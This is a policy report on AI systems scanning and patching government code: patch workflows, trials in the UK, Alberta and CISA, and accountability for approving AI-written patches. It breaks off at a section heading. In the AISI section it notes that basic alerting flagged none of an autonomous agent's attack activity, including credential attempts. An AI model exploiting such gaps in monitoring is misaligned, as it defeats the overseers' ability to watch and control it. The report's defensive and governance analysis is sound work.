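# Accountability and change control when AI reviews and repairs government code

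## How a code fix reaches a government service

Governments depend on software to pay pensions, issue licences and keep tax records. Software of any size contains mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, flaws in a program or its configuration that an attacker could use. A patch is a change to the code or configuration that is meant to remove a vulnerability. Public bodies (ministries, departments, agencies and other institutions that run services under public authority) have long employed people to find vulnerabilities and write patches. Some now give part of this work to AI systems, which can read source code, report flaws and draft repairs.

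Fixing a flaw takes roughly ten steps, and different people act at each. In an invented example, a benefits website lets claimants log in and read letters about their claims. Each letter has a number that appears in the page's web address. The site checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the letter belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can therefore change a digit in the web address and read a stranger's letter, which includes their income and home address.

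### From scan to ranking

Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to look for it. Security teams run scanning tools over a program's source code, which is kept in a repository along with the history of its changes. Developers also read one another's code, and outside testers sometimes try to break in. Conventional scanners mostly search for known patterns of error, so they have little to detect on the letters page, where the fault is a missing check. AI models may do better with flaws of this kind. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account by the UK government's Government Cyber Coordination Centre of its own trials, reports that models linked technical detail to business logic (what the service is supposed to do) and traced flaws from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

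The *DWP Technical Vulnerability Management Policy* normally requires staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays most British benefits, to get the product owner's agreement before they scan for vulnerabilities. They must also use approved machines, so that colleagues do not mistake the scan for an attack. The policy has no exemption for an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in several steps.

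A scan produces findings, which are unconfirmed reports of possible vulnerabilities. The UK Government Security Group's *Implementing a vulnerability management process* advises each team to keep a register of how it learned of a vulnerability, what the flaw affects, how severe it is and what the team has done about it. Findings also come from outside researchers, who sent 989 valid reports to a UK government reporting service in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's count in Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office signs up cyber security firm to assess vulnerabilities*.

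The next step is triage, which means sorting findings into real or false and urgent or not urgent. Developers and security staff usually do it, sometimes with a contractor's help. For the letters page, a tester can simply log in as one dummy claimant and ask for another's letter. Agents can now do much of this work. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Microsoft has offered US agencies a preview of a tool whose agents look for flaws and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. In the British trials, one team ran six agents in a chain, each challenging the previous one's result. The chain downgraded one finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was already in place. A member of the team still checked every line before escalating anything.

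Officials have a practical reason to insist on that check. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told a conference in October 2026 that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored and that he needs to "see proof" before he tells anybody to act, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

The letters flaw is not one of those, so it needs a rank, which sets the deadline for fixing it. The Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy (Secure by Design)*, a draft that still lacks a named approver, gives a team 14 days to remove a critical flaw and 90 days to remove a low one. The team must also reduce the danger of a critical flaw within 24 hours, before any full repair exists. One way is to add a compensating control, a safeguard elsewhere that makes an unpatched vulnerability less dangerous. For the letters flaw,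 this might be a rule that blocks any account requesting dozens of letters in a minute.

The Education draft gives the senior responsible owner, the official in overall charge of a programme, the job of setting priorities and makes the chief information security officer accountable for it. An AI system can propose a priority based on the code and the type of flaw. It is less likely to have the information that some claimants are hiding from violent partners, for whom a leaked address is much more dangerous, so someone who knows the service has to supply it.

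### From patch to live service

A developer now writes the patch. For the letters page, it may take only a few lines to check that the logged-in person owns the letter. The developer works on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main copy, where colleagues can see and comment on each altered line. If a contractor built the site, the developer may well work for the contractor. An AI agent can draft the same lines and open the same pull request. Simpler automation already does something similar. The Education draft tells teams to deal daily with vulnerabilities that automated pull requests can fix, and recommends a tool that monitors a program's third-party components.

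Before human review, the pull request triggers automated tests, small programs that run the software and check whether it does what it should. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of the projects examined on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, had a system to build and test each change automatically.

But tests only cover what somebody thought to test. Suppose the law lets a relative act for a claimant who cannot manage their own affairs. The relative logs in under their own name to read the claimant's letters, and the new check blocks access because the two names differ. If nobody wrote a test for relatives, every test still passes. An AI agent can write extra tests and run them in minutes, but the rule about relatives may appear only in a caseworkers' manual that the agent has never received.

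More testing also leaves the vulnerability open for longer. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the US government's standard guidance on the subject, describes this as a trade-off that many organisations have struggled with. Releasing a fix quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the vulnerability but raises the risk of breaking the service. Longer testing lowers that risk, though it can still miss problems.

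The patch then goes to an approver, the person whose consent lets it enter the live system, which is the copy of the software that the public uses. In many organisations more than one person has to agree. A second developer reads the pull request. For a larger change, a change board (a committee that considers planned changes together so that they do not collide) may set a date. The service owner, the official who answers for the service and accepts its risks, may also have to agree to any interruption. AI tools can summarise the change for these people, suggest who should review it and comment on the code. Kamalı and colleagues propose letting agents do more under the supervision of human reviewers, while keeping people at the key decision points to preserve judgment, accountability and the team's understanding of its own software. They have not tested this proposal in a working organisation.

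Operations staff, or the company that hosts the site, then release the patch. Much of the release is already automatic, with a chain of programs called a pipeline building and installing the new version. Some public bodies add a check to the pipeline that can block a release. The Ministry of Justice's *Vulnerability Scanning and Patch Management Guide* requires that software cannot be released without a record of a current vulnerability scan and of what the team did about the results. An AI agent with the right password could start a release as easily as a person can. Whether it may do so therefore depends mostly on the permissions the public body grants, and much less on how capable the model is.

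After release, somebody has to confirm that the patch took effect and monitor the service. Software does most of the monitoring, and an AI system can read logs faster than any engineer. On the letters page, the logs would show a jump in refused requests, and the relatives would contact the helpline.

Teams usually roll back a bad patch, which returns the system to its state before the change. Operations staff can do this quickly if they have prepared for it, and so could an agent. But rollback restores the vulnerability along with the old behaviour. The service owner has to expose everyone's letters again, lock the relatives out until a better patch is ready, or, if the team can do it, take the whole page down and send letters by post. The choice is not purely technical, because each option burdens different people.

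Many vulnerabilities never reach this stage. Souppaya and Scarfone list four responses to the risk: an organisation can accept it, mitigate it (by patching, for example), transfer part of it, for example to an insurer, or avoid it by removing the software. They also list reasons why a patch has to wait. The supplier may not have written one, or staff may have to deal with other patches first. For legacy code, meaning old code that a service still depends on, the supplier may have ended support, in which case it will never release a patch.

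### Three uses of AI

"AI fixing government code" can mean reporting flaws, proposing patches, or releasing patches without a person's approval, and these practices carry quite different risks.

When an AI system only reports flaws, a mistake mostly wastes staff time. A false finding makes a developer look for a flaw that doesn't exist, and a missed flaw leaves the service as exposed as it was before. The scanning itself carries some risk if the agent can reach live systems or private data. The government work that has drawn the most attention is largely limited to reporting flaws, such as the UK trial in iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) and the scanning at CISA that unnamed sources describe in NDTV's *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says "Finding isn't the same as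 fixing," and its participants' findings still had to go through the ordinary patching process.

When an AI proposes patches for a person to approve, safety depends on how well that person reviews them. A bad patch does no harm while it sits in a pull request, but it does harm if the reviewer misses the flaw and approves it. The patch that locked out the relatives would have looked sensible to most readers.

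If an AI system releases patches without a person's consent, the public may be the first to discover a mistake. Phones and office computers already update themselves overnight, and no organisation can keep up with patching without automation, as Souppaya and Scarfone argue. But somebody consented to those updates in advance by choosing a supplier and deciding to accept its patches as they arrive. The supplier has also usually tested the patch, and thousands of other customers will run into any fault at about the same time. A patch for one benefits website has no other users, and if an AI model wrote it and no person read it, nobody has vouched for it. Advance consent might still be reasonable for some narrow kinds of AI-written patch, but a public body would have to justify that separately rather than rely on the record of ordinary software updates.

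### What sets public bodies apart

Private companies follow much the same steps, but government differs in who is harmed when a step goes wrong and who can demand an explanation.

Benefits claimants cannot switch to another provider when a service fails, as a bank's customers can. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that on 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyber attack and took its online services down as a precaution. Some 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, that August. Regular payments continued, but when the Universal Credit site returned the following week, people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The department promised to backdate delayed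 claims, and its notice *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* said it would not penalise people who could not report a change in their circumstances. The episode shows how an outage affects claimants, whether an attacker or a bad patch causes it. It is not evidence about flaws in code, because in the first days ministers did not describe how the attackers got in.

Legislation sets who may claim a benefit and how much they receive, and the code applies those rules. A patch that accidentally alters the calculation could change what people receive even though the law has not changed. Legal duties can also delay a good patch. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of an organisation that may only use officially certified encryption software, when the patched version has not yet been certified.

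Responsibility is often spread across several organisations. The Work and Pensions policy binds outside companies that run or host systems for the department, and requires them to agree with the department's teams who is accountable for what. UK government policy also favours publishing code, so outsiders can often use AI to examine it as easily as officials can. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that a security researcher at the firm ControlPlane used AI in 2026 to examine 349 public-sector codebases and found leaked credentials or other vulnerabilities in two-thirds of them. One working password had been public for 18 months. The body concerned says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report.

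Public bodies must also be able to explain their actions afterwards. Records laws may require them to keep documents about a change and disclose them on request. The Work and Pensions department requires its teams to record the patches they apply, enter exceptions on a risk register and be ready to show auditors evidence of compliance. Legislatures can also question ministers. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister answered questions about the attack on the department before a House of Commons committee four days after it was detected. The Work and Pensions Secretary also answered to the Commons, though neither man is likely to have read the department's code.

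An AI agent could do at least part of every step, from the first scan to the rollback. Which steps can a public body delegate to an agent while keeping someone accountable for the result?

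## What governments have done with AI code review

Governments have so far delegated mainly the early steps, scanning and triage, to AI. British departments used AI models to look for flaws. The Canadian province of Alberta went further and had a model write patches and rebuild whole programs, with staff approving the results. In the United States, CISA reportedly scans other agencies' code with a model, though CISA has not confirmed this. Nearly everything known about these efforts comes from the bodies that ran them, their suppliers or unnamed sources.

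### The British hackathons

In mid-2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the science ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre, ran weekly hackathons for a month. Teams from nine government organisations took part, helped by specialists from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The organisers gave the teams access to the most capable AI models available and let them build their own tools. Each week they noted what had worked and built on it.

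The teams scanned only code that departments had already published, partly for convenience. According to the centre, code passes extensive checks before publication, so a department can send it to a model's supplier with little further review. This let the teams start quickly, but the results provide little evidence about the closed systems that hold much of government's older code. The centre plans to include closed code in a second phase.

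Three teams' methods appear in the centre's account, and they differ in where they put the effort.

One team built the chain of six agents described earlier, named triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. The centre does not explain them individually, but their names suggest that they in turn picked out suspicious code, tested whether the suspicion held, examined the code more closely, followed the path an attacker would take, reached a verdict and wrote it up. A team member handled escalation manually, and also rechecked that each flaw was exposed to attackers and discarded false findings.

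Another team began with conventional scanners, which are cheap to run and produce the same results every time. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys left in code, Trivy for components with known vulnerabilities, Semgrep for risky patterns, and Hadolint for mistakes in the files that package a program for release. The scanners produced a ranked list, which a model then worked through in three stages. It first treated the list as leads and read the source code itself, guided by two public catalogues of common weaknesses, OWASP and CWE. It then tried to combine separate findings into a route for an attack, with a sub-agent assigned to each possible route. Two minor flaws can add up to a serious one. For example, if one page reveals usernames and the login form allows unlimited guesses, an attacker can use both to break into accounts. In the last stage, the model checked whether each finding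 was viable.

The third method was meant to make expertise reusable. After auditing hundreds of its services, one department condensed what it had learned into five "Skills", packages of instructions for Claude, the AI model made by the US company Anthropic. Another team could then run the same audit on a new repository without working out the method again.

The centre published only a combined total, so outsiders cannot tell which method found the most real flaws for the least work. It concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, and that the best findings still relied heavily on people who could break the problem down and supply context.

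The combined total was 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker get past a login, read private data or run programs on a government machine. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had compensating controls in place, so fewer than 407 were new, dangerous flaws. The centre gives no breakdown by severity, and it does not say how many repositories the teams scanned or how many false findings they discarded. It says that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. How much that lack of evidence shows depends on the logs available to the departments, which the centre does not describe.

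The models cost £13,000 in tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers charge. That comes to about £32 per finding, which is cheap for security work, but it leaves out the participants' wages and the time departments later spent confirming and patching the flaws. The centre warns that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them, and that weak filtering shifts this work onto security teams that are already stretched.

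An outsider has since done something similar with fewer resources. The ControlPlane researcher mentioned earlier scanned 349 public codebases across 33 public bodies, using commercially available Claude models. ITPro quotes a security analyst at another firm as saying the scan found over 100 serious flaws. The researcher himself considered the flaws unsophisticated, calling them "all daft stuff". His results cast doubt on whether checks before publication reliably catch simple mistakes. They don't show that the hackathons failed, because nobody has established whether the two efforts covered the same repositories.

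### Where the staff time goes

AISI's trial on its own systems gives a better idea of the cost that the £13,000 leaves out. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search by AISI's engineers for mistakes in how they had set up their research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real users or data. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and asked whether a model could use it to reach other people's data or credentials.

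They tried three approaches. In the simplest, they gave a commercial coding agent the platform's private source code and asked it for a security review. In another, they gave an agent a researcher's access to the staging copy and told it to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. The third paired a model with a security specialist, who approved each action before the model took it and followed up promising leads by hand.

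Source code review was the easiest approach to start but needed the most human time. It produced the most reports that the model labelled "high" or "critical", but an engineer who knew the code judged many of them less serious or impossible to exploit. Some described the engineers' deliberate choices. In other cases, the model had not looked for a protection that existed elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers, who are usually the hardest to spare from other work, could separate these reports from the ones that mattered.

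The other two approaches both uncovered a serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An attacker could link five steps to read other users' data without the victims clicking anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw.

The difference is probably because an agent that carries out an attack has shown that the attack works, while an agent that only reads code is predicting that it would. But live testing needs a safe environment, and many old government systems may not have an up-to-date copy to attack. Live testing can also go unnoticed. AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, although a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

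AISI evaluated its own work, but it reported unflattering results, such as the noisy reviews and the silent alarm, which is some reason to trust the account. It did not publish the number of findings, the share that were false or the hours its engineers spent. The trial is still directly relevant to the hackathons, because the teams there also worked mainly from source code. If the same pattern held there, staff time cost far more than the tokens.

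### How many flaws, and how many fixed

Later British figures are larger and harder to interpret. In a Reuters report carried by CNA on 1 December 2026, a government spokesperson confirmed that AI tools had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. The spokesperson called the pilot Project Dromos and said the government was providing another £24 million to expand AI-powered defences. The confirmation followed a newspaper report and came a day after the Prime Minister said that attackers may have used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. The government therefore had a strong interest in showing that it was also using AI for defence.

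*1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian news article, gives a more exact count. It reports that two pilots in 18 departments found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories. The article attributes these figures to UK Parliament documents, so they are second-hand. The average is about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

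The 407 hackathon findings are probably part of the 1,352, though no official seems to have said so. The centre had announced that its second phase would include more departments, which fits the rise from nine organisations to 18 and the mention of two pilots. The December report also describes a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. That flaw closely resembles the hackathons' most notable finding, a flaw in an automated workflow. The spokesperson's assurance about critical weaknesses matches the centre's own almost word for word.

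If the 1,352 flaws include the 407, the rest of the work produced 945. If they don't, the total is 1,759. It is safer to use 1,352 alone, because adding the two figures may count the same flaws twice. It is also unclear whether "Project Dromos" is one pilot programme or two, because the spokesperson applied the name to one, while the parliamentary total covers two.

The accounts also differ on how much departments repaired. The centre and the December spokesperson make the narrowest claim, that departments fixed all *critical* weaknesses. The centre adds that departments patched critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. Neither says what happened to the other weaknesses.

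The government made a stronger claim when it announced new AI security measures on 12 October. Its statement, as relayed by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), said two pilots had helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". The trade press omitted the qualifications altogether. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* states that the government discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, and the magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* repeats that departments patched the 400-odd hackathon flaws.

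These versions could all be true. Departments may have fixed the critical flaws first and worked through the others over the summer. But "helped identify and fix over a thousand" doesn't mean every finding has been closed, and "potential" leaves open whether all of them were real. The claim about critical weaknesses has the best support, but even that depends on who decided which flaws were critical, since a department can meet the standard by repairing a flaw or by ranking it lower.

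The number of findings still open and the time departments took to close findings would settle much of this. The government does have figures on repair times for work separate from the AI pilots. In his October speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. No similar figure for the pilots has appeared alongside their totals.

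The £24 million pays for expansion, not for the work that produced the 1,352 findings, and the government has not given a cost for Project Dromos itself. The sum is more than 1,800 times what the hackathons spent on tokens. This is partly because the programme is larger, since Moise reports that the money is also meant to protect local authorities, hospitals and schools. The rest of the difference is presumably because running a model is only a small part of the cost of securing a system.

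### Alberta: from findings to patches

Alberta is the best-documented case of a government using AI to write the repairs as well. The supplier, Anthropic, published its account, *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, in July 2026. The province's Ministry of Technology and Innovation maintains the systems of all 27 provincial ministries, about 1,280 applications in 3,400 repositories. Most of that code had never had a systematic security review. Some of the code handles tax records and social services case files, so the scan covered the kind of closed, sensitive systems that the British hackathons left out.

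Around 50 agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its models, went through 466 million lines of code in 20 hours. In each repository, a rules engine, a conventional program that matches code against known patterns, first flagged anything suspicious. The model then reviewed the flags and cited the exact file and line for each finding so that a developer could check it.

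To scan 466 million lines in twenty hours, each agent had to cover about 130 lines a second. The two stages help explain that speed, because a rules engine can scan all the code quickly while the model concentrates on what the rules have flagged. But if the model read only flagged code, the scan could have overlooked absent checks like the one on the letters page. Anthropic says the scan found issues that traditional scanners had missed, which suggests the model read beyond the flagged code, but it gives no examples.

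The ministry's team estimates that the same review would otherwise have taken about six and a half years. Anthropic does not explain how the team reached this figure. The comparison also seems to count time only until the scan ended, before developers had checked the findings.

According to Anthropic, Claude could "often" generate a fix, test it and build the new version. Many old systems lacked the automated tests needed to tell whether a patch was safe, so Claude wrote tests for those systems first. This is sensible practice because recording how a program behaves before changing it lets a developer see afterwards what the change broke. But if one model writes both the test and the patch and gets a rule wrong, such as one that lets a relative read a claimant's letters, both can contain the same error and the patch will still pass.

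Where code was too old or too tangled to patch efficiently, Claude rewrote it in a more modern language. Anthropic says some rebuilds took as little as four or five days. One replaced a subsidy programme's portal that developers had spent five months writing by hand about 25 years earlier. A rebuild is much harder to approve than a patch, which may change only a dozen lines that a person can read in full, because it replaces the whole program, including any undocumented rules added over the decades.

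In Alberta, the ministry's engineers reviewed and approved each patch before release, according to Anthropic. Anthropic does not say how many patches they reviewed, how long they spent on each or how many they rejected, so an outsider can tell only that a review step existed. A high rejection rate would suggest that the review was effective or that the patches were poor, while a rate near zero could mean that the patches were excellent or that the engineers approved them without much thought.

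The ministry has since built agents that check software as its staff develop it. A "red team" agent probes an application from outside, as an attacker would, and maps ways to exploit its weaknesses. A "blue team" agent then checks the application's defences against an international security standard and writes a repair plan that names the files to change. Each pass covers roughly 95 security controls. The ministry also plans to use Claude to merge one department's 185 old applications into 16 new ones.

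The province's own announcement, AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, gives the same headline figures and says that AI agents can cut the time to modernise critical systems by "as much as 95 per cent", which is a maximum rather than an average. *Canadian Province Deploys Claude To Scan 400 Million+ Lines Of Code* (Asokan, 2026) introduces the 95 per cent figure as a target for cutting the time and cost of detecting vulnerabilities, but the article's text makes clear that it concerns modernisation as a whole. The province thought that modernisation by conventional means would cost about 2 billion Canadian dollars and take more than a century. None of the three accounts gives the cost of the scan.

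They also do not report how many vulnerabilities the scan found, how many findings were false or how many patches failed. For technical detail, both the province and Anthropic refer readers to the Velocity White Papers, 21 papers that Alberta has published. The three accounts are not independent of one another, because Anthropic quotes the minister, the province's announcement quotes an Anthropic executive, and Asokan draws on both. They establish fairly well that a provincial government scanned all of its code in under a day and released patches that a model had written, but they do not show how good those patches were.

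### The United States: an early pilot and an unconfirmed audit

CISA tested AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in a pilot from late 2023 to early 2024, well before the current models existed. An executive order required the pilot. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes how the agency compared security products that used AI, including large language models, with products that did not. Staff tried the AI tools in security assessments of other federal bodies' networks and in a controlled environment.

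CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools rather than a replacement. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn a product and gained almost nothing from it, and some tools behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA had chosen a task with a testable definition of accuracy, but its public summary includes no accuracy figures and names no products.

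These findings are weak evidence of what AI can do now, because CISA tested only products available by the end of 2023. The advice to supplement existing tools is less dated, since Alberta's scan and one of the British teams both used a conventional scanner before a much more capable model.

CISA's more recent work is known only from leaks. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), in late April 2026 the National Security Agency had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but CISA did not. By July, three unnamed people had told Reuters, in the report that NDTV carried, that CISA was using Mythos to scan government repositories. The reported scanning took place despite Anthropic's dispute with the White House, which had just led to a temporary shutdown of the model's public version.

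One of those people said the work was being done by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across government. Two said the audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had examined or how serious the flaws were, and CISA did not respond to its follow-up questions. The scanning probably took place, since several people gave the same account. The number of vulnerabilities reported is not evidence of how well the scanning worked, because AISI's noisiest method also produced the most reports.

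Unlike Alberta's ministry, which scanned systems that it maintains and could repair, CISA's team examines code that belongs to other agencies, so it has to pass each finding to someone else before anyone can fix it. The sources do not describe how this handover works.

### What each programme disclosed

More detailed reporting is possible. The security company Trail of Bits keeps a public dashboard, *Issues found*, for a project that uses AI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. One snapshot showed 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Project maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of these, fewer than a quarter, and another 213 had a fix waiting for a decision. The remaining 1,357 had been reported or confirmed but had no fix yet, or had been closed during triage. Government departments may well do better, since open-source maintainers are often volunteers. A public body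 could publish the same counts without telling attackers where its flaws are.

| Programme | Code and tools | Who checked the output | Published results | Published cost | Source of the figures | Missing from those sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hackathons, 2026 | Public repositories of nine organisations; scanners and frontier models | Team members | 407 findings; all critical ones fixed | £13,000 in tokens | Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Number of repositories, severity breakdown, false findings, staff time |
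| Project Dromos and the two-pilot total, 2026 | 548 repositories in 18 departments; unnamed AI tools | Not stated | 1,352 vulnerabilities; all critical ones fixed | £24 million for expansion; none for the pilots | Government spokesperson, via CNA; parliamentary documents, via Moise | Overlap with the 407, findings still open, time to fix |
| AISI cloud test, 2026 | Staging copy of its research platform; several frontier models | AISI's engineers | Several real flaws fixed, including a five-step attack route | Under £1,000 in tokens | AISI | Number of findings, share that were false, staff hours |
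| Alberta, 2025–26 | 466 million lines in 3,400 repositories; rules engine and Claude Code | The ministry's engineers | Scan finished in 20 hours; patches released | None | Anthropic; the province, via AWNA | Number of findings, false findings, rejected or failed patches |
| CISA pilot, 2023–24 | Federal networks and a controlled environment; unnamed AI products | Not stated | Three general conclusions | None | CISA | Product names, accuracy figures |
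| CISA's reported use of Mythos, 2026 | Federal repositories, amount unknown; Mythos | Not stated | "A large number" of vulnerabilities | None | Unnamed sources, via NDTV | Amount of code, severity, false findings, fixes |

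## Who answers for a change that an AI proposed

An AI model can draft a patch and write an explanation of it, but it can't lose its job, appear before a committee or pay compensation, so a person or organisation has to answer for the patch.

### What accountability means

In everyday use, "accountable" can mean honest, open, in charge or to blame. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament, can demand that explanation, question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

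Those consequences range from a fine or dismissal to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can usually only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, which leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

Suppose the patch to the benefits website locks out relatives who act for claimants. The developer who approved it is accountable when the head of the service can call the developer in, ask why nobody tested the patch with a relative's login, judge the review careless and withdraw the developer's right to approve patches. Posting an apology in the team's chat channel does not by itself make the developer accountable.

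Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. A contractor may be responsible for writing a patch but answer only to their employer, while an official who wrote none of it answers to the minister. Dennis Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) instead uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to an outcome, and argues that the people who contributed should be the ones who must answer for it. Otherwise the incentive to be careful falls on the wrong people.

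Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it covers only what a court can enforce. Courts are one of at least five kinds of forum that Bovens describes, alongside political, administrative, professional and social forums. A department may have to compensate a claimant for a leaked letter even though no individual official pays anything. An official may also lose their post over a patch that broke no law.

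Code ownership can mean holding the copyright or looking after a particular part of a program. A government can own the copyright in code that nobody on its staff understands. Neither kind of ownership creates a forum where someone must answer for a change to the code.

Bovens also separates accountability from control and from transparency. Approval before release is a form of control because it affects what happens, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards. Publishing the number of flaws found is transparency, and it leads to accountability only if a specific person or body can question the number. A public body can therefore require approval for every patch and still not require anyone to explain a bad one.

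### The rule that public bodies have written down

Three governments have written similar rules about who answers for AI-assisted work, with differences that matter when something goes wrong.

The most direct rule is in *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), an engineering standard from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. A team keeps "full accountability" for its AI-assisted code. The ministry classes AI systems as tools, so "team" means the people in it. Suitably qualified and experienced people must review and approve the code before it reaches the live system, and the team must be confident that it understands what it is running.

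*ADR 011* (2025), a Western Australian Government decision record still marked "Proposed", calls for a person to review and approve every decision an AI tool makes. It also calls for clear human responsibility and the power to override or reject the tool's recommendations. It would bar AI tools from holding passwords to live systems, so an agent could not release its own patch.

The Government of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025) makes each business area accountable for all its AI outputs and the head of each department accountable for AI use there. Staff must oversee AI systems, but the policy does not require a person to approve each output before release. Anthropic reports that Alberta's engineers approved every patch Claude wrote, which is more than the policy requires.

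Alberta's policy comes closest to Bovens's definition because it names bodies that can follow up a breach, including internal auditors, the auditor general and the privacy commissioner, and allows for disciplinary action. The Home Office standard names no forum or consequences, though line management and civil service discipline presumably provide both.

Three documents are too few to show what most public bodies do. Open-source projects, which accept code from strangers, have reached a similar position. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the rules of 67 projects and communities that already regulated AI contributions. Forty mainly allowed AI under conditions such as disclosure, testing and human accountability, 14 mainly prohibited it, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality rules. The Jaeger project tells contributors, "You own everything you submit," and CloudNativePG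 never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer.

These projects require the contributor who submits the code to be able to explain and revise it. In government, an agent may open the pull request itself, which leaves only the approver to answer for the change. A public body that wanted the same protection could require a named developer to adopt each AI-written patch as their own before anyone else reviewed it.

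### Why an approver might fairly answer for a patch

None of the three governments argues for its rule at any length. The best case for it probably runs as follows:

1. The approver has the authority to decide whether the patch goes live.
2. The approver can understand what the patch does.
3. The approver has time to judge it.
4. The approver can refuse it.
5. Therefore, an approver who consents has chosen to release the patch and can fairly answer for that choice.

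The premises match the usual conditions for individual responsibility. Thompson holds that a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Approvers help to cause the outcome because they have authority over the change. They do not act in ignorance if they understand the change and have time to review it, and they do not act under compulsion if they are free to refuse it.

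A developer who approves a change usually controls little else, which is a problem for the premise about authority. Other people chose the AI tool, set the deadline and decided years ago not to write tests. Thompson answers this sort of difficulty by describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to hold one person responsible for an entire oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped a safety precaution at the well. Likewise, the developer can answer for whether the code does what the pull request claims, and the service owner for accepting the risk of releasing it that day. The public body has to settle this division beforehand, or each of them can claim afterwards to have relied on the other.

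It is hard to ensure that reviewers understand a change proposed by an AI. Kamalı and colleagues note that reviewers often don't know the reasons for a change. An AI-written patch may have no human author who can explain them. Neat formatting doesn't show that a patch works, either. Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, who complained of well-formatted AI-assisted code that "did nothing it said it did".

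But the approver only has to understand the patch, which is ordinary code that a developer can read and run, not the model that wrote it. This argument is convincing for the few lines that fix the letters page but much weaker for Alberta's rebuilds of whole programs. An approver who cannot follow a change that large should refuse it or ask for it in smaller pieces. Ignorance is also a limited excuse. Thompson argues that competent officials should expect common patterns of fault, even if they could not have foreseen the specific mistake. Once a few AI-written patches have broken undocumented rules, an approver can hardly claim to be surprised when another does.

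Public bodies turn to AI partly because they have too few experts, so they may also lack time to review its work. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises this difficulty about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Patches are a somewhat easier case, because reading one can take far less time than finding the flaw and writing the repair. A team can therefore benefit from AI and still read every patch if it limits how many it takes on. Two minutes per patch is not enough time for a proper review. Whether reviewers stay careful as the number of patches rises is an empirical question.

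Refusing a patch also leaves a known vulnerability open. If an attacker exploits it before a better patch is ready, the approver may take the blame, so approving the patch can feel safer as a 14-day deadline approaches. Defenders of the rule can answer that other options remain after a refusal. The developer can write another patch, and the service owner can add a compensating control or formally accept the risk for another week. The approver still needs to be able to say no without damaging their career, and a written power to override doesn't guarantee that.

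The argument works for a small patch in a well-staffed team, but all four premises have to hold at once, and the approver's managers control most of them. If a premise fails because of a manager's decision, the manager should answer for the part that the approver could not control.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

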